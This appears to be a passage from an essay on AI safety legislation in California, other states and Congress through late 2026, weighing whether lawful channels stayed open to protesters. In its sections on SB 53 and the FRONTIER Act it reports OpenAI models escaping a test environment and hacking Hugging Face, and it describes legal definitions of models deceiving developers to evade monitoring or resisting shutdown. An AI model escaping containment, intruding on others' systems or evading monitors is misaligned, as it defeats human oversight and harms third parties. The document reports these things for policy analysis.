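Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, among the researchers who backed it. Elon Musk also supported it. Its opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Californian Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic objected to an earlier version, obtained amendments, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, argued that it "would have stifled AI innovation" and put California's lead in the industry at risk.

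The legislature examined SB 1047 at length. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, six committees considered the bill and voted 53 to 4 for it in total, and legislators amended it ten times. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition grew as the bill neared passage, when companies also had the most reason to lobby, but supporters won every vote comfortably.

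### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions", regardless of whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical study of where AI systems were heading.

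Newsom stressed that he did not reject the bill's aim. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. On the same day, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

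Politicians who veto popular bills often praise the goal, so this language proves little on its own. Newsom's later conduct is better evidence, and it does not fit all of his stated reasons. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. It also leaves out small specialised models and disregards the setting in which people use a system. If those faults justified vetoing SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. Newsom could answer that a false sense of security matters less in a law meant only to make companies more open. But it seems more likely that he objected to how much SB 1047 required of companies, which campaigners can bargain over if they make concessions.

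### A closed channel or a nearly open one

There is a reasonable case that the veto showed a closed channel. Campaigners had persuaded both houses, but one official, Governor Newsom, vetoed the bill after many of the state's most powerful companies objected. The legislature could have overridden him with two-thirds of each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 needed for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the required 54. Legislators did not hold an override vote, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades. Voters could not punish Newsom at the next election for governor either, because term limits barred him from running.

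But the same figures show that the campaign came very close to succeeding. Six more votes in the Assembly, or a different decision by the governor, would have produced a law with audits, large penalties and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The term limit also meant that the governor would leave office by January 2027. The campaign did not meet Rawls's condition, because the majority had moved in its favor. Markovits's theory gives disobedience little more support, because the legislature had debated the bill openly for over six months and an elected governor gave public reasons for his decision.

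People close to the bill expected another attempt. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation. Even CalChamber, while thanking Newsom, expected work on new standards in 2025. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* dates the first version of the next bill, SB 53, to 7 January 2025, which was 46 days before the blockade of OpenAI on 22 February.

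A protester who checked that Saturday would therefore have found a governor's expert group at work and a new bill from the same senator. Legislators had not yet written the law that eventually passed, because they would base it on the expert group's report, which was unfinished. She could reasonably have doubted that Newsom would sign anything strong, but she would have had much less reason to conclude that the legislature had finished with the subject.

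### The working group and the second bill

Newsom's experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes how the bill drew on the report.

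The working group recommended that policymakers consider marginal risk, the danger these models add to what older technologies such as search engines already make possible. It wanted companies to disclose how they assess and reduce risk, and compared the situation to the tobacco industry, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. It also proposed an accident reporting system that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. These proposals would help the state find out what companies know, but they leave for later the question of what it should forbid.

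SB 53 followed that approach. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and Anthropic supported it. Two technology industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. CalChamber and two other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The Senate passed an early text by 37 to 0 in May. The Assembly passed the final text on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, and the Senate approved the changes a day later by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. He presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

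The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the outline of SB 1047 and removes most of its force:

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Survived, with a different second threshold |
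| Safety plan | Before training, with a duty of reasonable care | Published "framework" describing the company's own approach | Survived, weaker |
| Risk assessment | Test before release and keep repeatable records | Publish summaries of assessments made under the framework | Survived, weaker |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No prohibition | Dropped |
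| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required; the company must disclose how far outsiders took part | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Survived, mostly slower |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, for harm or imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Much lower, but easier to trigger |
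| Other remedies against developers | Damages and injunctions | Civil penalty only, apart from whistleblower cases | Mostly dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents | Survived, narrower |
| Computing clusters | Identity checks and ability to cut customers off | No duties | Dropped |
| State oversight | Nine-member board approves regulations | A state department recommends new definitions | Dropped |
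| Public computing cluster for research | Planned, subject to funding | Planned, subject to funding | Survived |
| Internal use of models | Covered by the safety plan from the start of training | Regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risk to the state | New form |

The largest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is who decides what is safe. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, a standard a judge could have applied regardless of what the company's own plan allowed. SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework and follow it. This makes a voluntary promise binding, but the company may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days.

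Much of the weakening came late. The Assembly committee's analysis for its hearing on 11 September 2025 lists changes legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits, which an earlier draft had delayed until 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. These amendments dated from 5 September, eight days before the final vote, and according to the analysis some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. At least one amendment made the bill stricter for companies by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk. The threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in an earlier version, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and is more than 50 in the enacted law.

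A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and an even smaller share for the much larger companies that the blockaders have in mind. A fine that small will not deter a company from releasing a valuable model, although the publicity and the risk of a wider investigation might.

SB 53 gave safety campaigners statewide rules, but it also closed a smaller channel by preventing sympathetic cities from setting stronger ones. It overrides any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This limits what Kaufmyn can achieve with her plan to turn Stop AI's attention to San Francisco's City Hall. The supervisors can still pass resolutions, hold hearings and lobby Sacramento, but SB 53 is written to override a city ordinance about the risk she fears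 most.

### The law in use

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in violation of OpenAI's own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against behaviour such as deception or the sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

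The dispute shows a weakness in a law that enforces a company's own words. If the words are unclear, the company can claim that it always meant the reading it has satisfied. A court could reject that claim, but only the attorney general can bring the case. A group like the Midas Project can complain and publicise its complaint, but it cannot sue under the law itself. Before 2026, though, it would have had no statute to complain under, because no law on frontier AI required OpenAI to follow its own framework.

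A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 October the attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also invited anyone with information about such incidents to contact his office, giving the public another lawful way to press their concerns.

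On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and had misled the public about its precautions. He blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI's spokesman answered that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

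The news reports list public nuisance and unfair competition as the legal grounds and do not mention SB 53. Neither ground depends on a law about AI, and both offer the state more than SB 53 does. If each of the 80 incidents had violated SB 53 once, the penalties would have totaled at most $80 million. Under the general law, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

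SB 53's definition of an incident, which legislators narrowed in the September amendments, may also have mattered. SB 1047 would have required a company to report a model that acted on its own initiative, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company in which nobody was hurt therefore fits SB 1047's definition more easily than SB 53's.

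The lawsuit is nevertheless strong evidence against the claim that industry controls California's institutions. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the AI industry had attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper says the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued one of those two companies, three days before protesters sat down in the doorway of the other.

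### New York, Illinois, Utah and California again

New York passed the next state law on frontier AI. Assemblyman Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and both houses passed it that June. The version they passed barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

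Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's law. The amended version drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, stricter than California's 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, just under 22 months after its introduction.

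In both California and New York, the two largest centres of the American technology business, the legislature passed a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and the governor accepted a disclosure law in its place. Newsom's SB 53 made the New York law easier to pass, and it also gave opponents a weaker text that they could ask New York to adopt instead.

Illinois later went beyond California on audits with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. In California, audits had been in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and legislators removed them from SB 53 before he signed it in 2025. On 9 September 2026, he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent auditing of AI systems. This history fits Walzer's remark that politics is an art of repetition, although the later laws did not restore SB 1047's ban on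 release or its duty to build a shutdown capability.

A state bill can fail for reasons outside the state. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. In February 2026 the White House, which was trying to stop states from regulating AI, sent Utah's legislators a letter opposing the bill, and it failed. Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and unseated the incumbent.

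If the letter decided the matter, the defeat counts as a reason for disobedience under Markovits's theory, because outside pressure cut short a debate among elected representatives. A campaigner in Utah in the spring of 2026 could fairly have called the channel blocked. But the election victory of the bill's sponsor suggests that voters did not mind that he had defied the White House over AI, and it gave him a seat from which to try again. A local race depends on many things besides AI, so his victory is only weak evidence that Utah would pass such a bill next time.

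### Binding law, but no pause

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 694 days (nearly 23 months) after SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024 and 459 days (about 15 months) after the veto. Kaufmyn warned of extinction within one to three years. If the danger was a year away, even this fairly quick success would have come too late. If it was three years away, a 694-day campaign starting on the day of the blockade would have put a law into force by mid-January 2027, more than a year before the danger arrived. Ellen's longer forecast left time for several such campaigns.

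Defenders of lawful advocacy can draw a strong argument from this record. Campaigners lost to a veto, changed their bill, and had binding rules in place within two years. The rules applied to companies that had opposed them. Other states copied or extended them, audit requirements returned, and California's attorney general sued one of the world's most valuable companies. For people who demand safety rules, the claim that no lawful options were left was already doubtful in February 2025 and was false by January 2026. The gaps that remained were a reason to go back to legislators who had shown they would pass such laws.

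The same facts also support a less hopeful interpretation. The laws require companies to describe what they are doing, report some accidents and, in Illinois, let auditors check. They do not require any company to stop training a model, however dangerous, and they no longer stop it from releasing one. To someone who thinks that building superintelligence is itself the danger, these requirements are not even a partial success, because a company can comply fully with SB 53 and still build it. Two governors rejected the provisions closest to what such a person wants.

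Campaigners might still use disclosure to win stricter rules. Incident reports and published risk assessments could give legislators the evidence that Newsom said was missing in 2024. That process has barely started. SB 53 keeps individual incident reports out of public view, and the state's first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2027. When protesters gathered outside Anthropic in November 2026, it was still unknown whether disclosure would lead to stricter rules or let politicians feel that they had dealt with the problem.

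None of these bills proposed a pause, so they are only indirect evidence of how one would fare in a state legislature, but that evidence is discouraging. Newsom vetoed a bill that left companies free to train whatever they liked and required them to take reasonable care before release. A bill to halt training would have required far more, and companies could have threatened to move the work elsewhere. Supporters of a pause therefore have good reason to expect to lose in Sacramento, and they don't have to lose there before trying elsewhere. But this is a reason to take the demand to Congress, which could bind every company in the country, before taking it to a company's offices.

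## Congress, the White House and the 2026 elections

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier AI safety. Senate Democrats had formed an AI working group three years earlier and called in technology leaders, but Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, conceded in November that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything". According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, the Republicans who had led both chambers for two years focused mostly on innovation. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in January 2025.

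A protester outside OpenAI in February 2025 therefore had good reason to think Congress would not pass safety rules in 2025 or 2026. Voters could next replace its members in the 2026 elections, 20 months later.

### The fight over preemption

For much of that time, the debate in Washington was about whether a federal law should displace state AI laws, which is called preemption. Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of national rules instead of fifty sets of state rules. In its broadest form, preemption would have closed off the state legislatures, the only American legislative channel that was producing safety rules.

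Republicans first put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to take it out. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts that supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed.

Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he was trying to make such laws expensive for states. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

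That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits every six months. In exchange, for three years states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use the models.

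Safety groups opposed the bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to press Trahan, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, among the critics and two technology trade associations among the supporters. The leaders of the House Democrats' own AI commission rejected the draft even as a basis for discussion.

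Obernolte and Trahan compromised in July by introducing the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The ban on state rules was narrower than in June, but it no longer had an expiry date. In November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal standard, so states could still set stricter rules.

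Over sixteen months, the proposals shrank from a ten-year moratorium to a federal minimum. This was a success for lawful advocacy, though its value depends on how the states used the power they kept to regulate AI. If the moratorium had passed in July 2025, California would probably have been unable to enforce SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to pass their own laws. The 99–1 vote against the moratorium was therefore a substantial win for people who want safety rules, even though it created no new rule.

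AI safety groups can claim only part of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. Unions, consumer advocates and state officials had their own reasons to oppose preemption, and a senator could vote against the moratorium simply to protect her state's right to legislate. The vote does not show that 99 senators were worried about human extinction, or even that they wanted frontier AI regulated.

It is also much easier to stop a bill in Congress than to pass one. Campaigners benefited from this when they were defending state laws, and the industry will benefit from it when campaigners ask for a pause. The defeat of preemption is good evidence that technology companies do not always get what they want from Congress, but it is poor evidence that Congress would restrict them.

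### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most developed federal proposal for safety rules. It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California, and adds duties as companies grow. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years count as "large" and would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department.

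The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the verifier judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This goes further than SB 53, under which each company writes the standard it must meet. But if the possible harm is human extinction, the result depends almost entirely on how probable the verifier thinks extinction is. A verifier who put the chance at one in a billion and one who put it at one in ten would reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and researchers disagree by about that much.

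The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so a company would find it harder to argue that an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 fell outside the law.

The most important provision for the blockaders is an emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would work in stages:

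1. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts up to 45 days, or somewhat less if a hearing ends sooner.
3. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts its length at 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding.
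4. A company that disobeys could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary's order could stop training, which SB 1047's ban on release could not. By default, the order would also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended one. The bill has Republican sponsors, and in these respects it comes closer to a pause than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

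The bill is still far from the pause that Trazzi and others want. The Secretary would have to name particular models and developers, find the danger imminent and keep renewing the order. The Secretary could also choose not to act, and would serve a president who opposes regulation. The bill would even bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. By contrast, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an administration could use powers of this kind to punish companies it dislikes. It wants officials to persuade a judge before they shut down any model.

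Trahan's November rewrite would strengthen the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she wants more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. These measures fall short of the ban on recursive self-improvement that some of the protesters outside Anthropic wanted. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, which could lose her Republican votes that she will probably need. By late November she had published an outline but no bill text.

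### The kill switch and the ban

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act and two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

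Neither bill would satisfy Stop AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes much closer. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An individual who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

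*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. The definition includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also includes a system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. This breadth suits Stop AI, whose demand also covers AGI. Congress cannot bind foreign laboratories, but according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere and to use export controls to the same end.

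The ban's definition could cover too much or too little. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes criteria such as the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, so if a single criterion is enough, the ban might reach existing models. If a system has to meet all of them, a company could avoid the ban by designing a system that fails one. A congressional hearing would be the normal place to work this out.

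According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. So the blockaders of February 2025 acted a year and a half before anyone had seriously put their main demand to Congress. They could have predicted, probably correctly, that Congress would refuse, but they could not say that it had. Sanders had proposed a kind of pause somewhat earlier, in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on new AI data centres. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented it as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity.

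| Proposal | Closest demand | Main gap for supporters of that demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Safety rules, with a limited power to pause | Overrides state safety laws | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Safety rules | May lose its Republican co-author | No bill text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Safety rules | Leaves out incidents during testing | In committee |
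| Data centre moratorium | Pause | Existing data centres could keep training models | No vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause and ban | Cannot bind other countries | No vote |

None of these bills moved quickly. Eleven other bills based on the June draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, and Obernolte complained of "a frustratingly slow process". He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a milder kill-switch proposal, said an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold,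 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. In late November Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to entrench weak AI regulation", 2026). For a campaigner who wants strong rules, a hurried law that overrode the states could be worse than another delay.

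### Voluntary measures from the White House

While Congress debated, Trump chose voluntary measures. In early June 2026 he signed an executive order under which federal agencies would review new frontier models if the companies agreed. On 29 September, five weeks before the elections, he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that no court can enforce. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, use an external auditor and set up a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

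An outside auditor could find real problems, and refusing an audit would do some harm to a company that had publicly promised one. But the accord has no penalties, and a company about to be overtaken by a rival could abandon it. The accord could also make legislation harder to pass, if opponents argue that the companies are already doing what a law would require. It does not give even campaigners who want only safety rules the rules they seek. It offers nothing to those who want a pause or a ban, since the companies promised only to manage their work on superintelligence.

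### Money and the 2026 elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 tested the protesters' complaint that the industry was buying American politics. Two networks spent heavily on AI policy through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter oversight.

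NDTV Profit gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time:

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence that its spending won races, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed campaign finance records five days before the election and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on candidates who are certain to win may make them more receptive later, but it does not change who is elected.

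The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, so a lack of money from safety advocates does not explain his loss. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the industry did not gain a vote for its position. State legislators elsewhere might still conclude from Bores's defeat that writing an AI safety law is dangerous.

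Two other politicians who worked on state AI laws won seats in the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will represent San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, also won with Public First's help. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost in a strongly Republican state to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

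Some of the industry's donors lost their enthusiasm. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future is known to have spent $54 million, about a quarter of the $200 million that observers had expected.

Gupta, the student organiser at the Washington sit-in, was right that the industry was trying to influence elections, but the results are strong evidence that it had not shut out supporters of safety rules. The results are less encouraging for supporters of a pause or a ban, because the money supporting safety rules also came largely from people who build or invest in AI. No network of comparable size campaigned to stop frontier development, so voters in most of these races chose between lighter and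 stricter regulation of an industry that both networks wanted to grow.

A few winners went further on their own initiative. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, has called for a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, called for a pause on AI development, but he campaigned mainly against local data centres. Their victories show that a candidate can hold these positions and win, at least in a good year for Democrats.

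### What the voters were worried about

Democrats won both chambers. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

The 56% is limited evidence of concern about superintelligence because the question combined AI with data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run the models. Many voters dislike data centres because they fear higher electricity bills, heavy use of water or the loss of land near their homes. Someone with those worries could answer yes without having thought about superintelligence. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes concerned what companies may build in particular places. A company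 could satisfy the voters by building somewhere else or paying for its own power, and still train a more dangerous model at the new site.

Congress's behaviour after the election suggests that electricity costs are easier to act on than frontier safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protection for electricity customers against the cost of data centres. No bill on frontier safety had received such a vote. Campaigners could still use anger about electricity bills to build a coalition for safety rules, as unions and consumer groups had helped build one against preemption. But concern about data centres is not evidence of majority support for a pause in AI research, let alone a permanent ban.

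WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) attributes the Democratic victory to many factors, including the newly prominent issue of AI, and notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI. If voters were mainly rewarding support for AI safety, Republicans backed by Public First should have done well. But Stan reports that in Fortune magazine's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertisements.

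Still, politicians respond to what they think voters care about. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects that on AI, members of Congress will fear their constituents more than the industry's money. The election gave them a reason to act but did not settle how much they would do.

### The veto

Trump's term runs until January 2029, and until then he can veto any bill. If every member votes and all the Democrats stay together, their majorities fall short of what they would need to overrule him:

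| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

Safety rules might clear these hurdles. The FRONTIER Act already has Republican sponsors in the House. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. The Cato Institute expects the threat of a veto to favour narrow, restrained bills, and welcomes this. A president who has already accepted outside audits in a voluntary accord might sign a bill that requires them, especially if it also overrode state laws. Supporters of safety rules would then have to decide, as they did in June, whether the bargain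 was worth it.

A pause has much worse prospects. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would need votes from at least four Republican senators to pass the Senate, and probably more, because many Democrats have not endorsed a ban. Trump would almost certainly veto it. Congress could override the veto only if enough Republicans changed their minds, and perhaps only a disaster would persuade them.

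Even if the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, companies would have at least a year after enactment before they had to publish their frameworks and undergo their first audits. If Trump signed it in the summer of 2027, these main duties would begin in the summer of 2028 at the earliest. That would be soon enough if a catastrophe came in the 2030s, but too late if the early end of Kaufmyn's forecast proved right.

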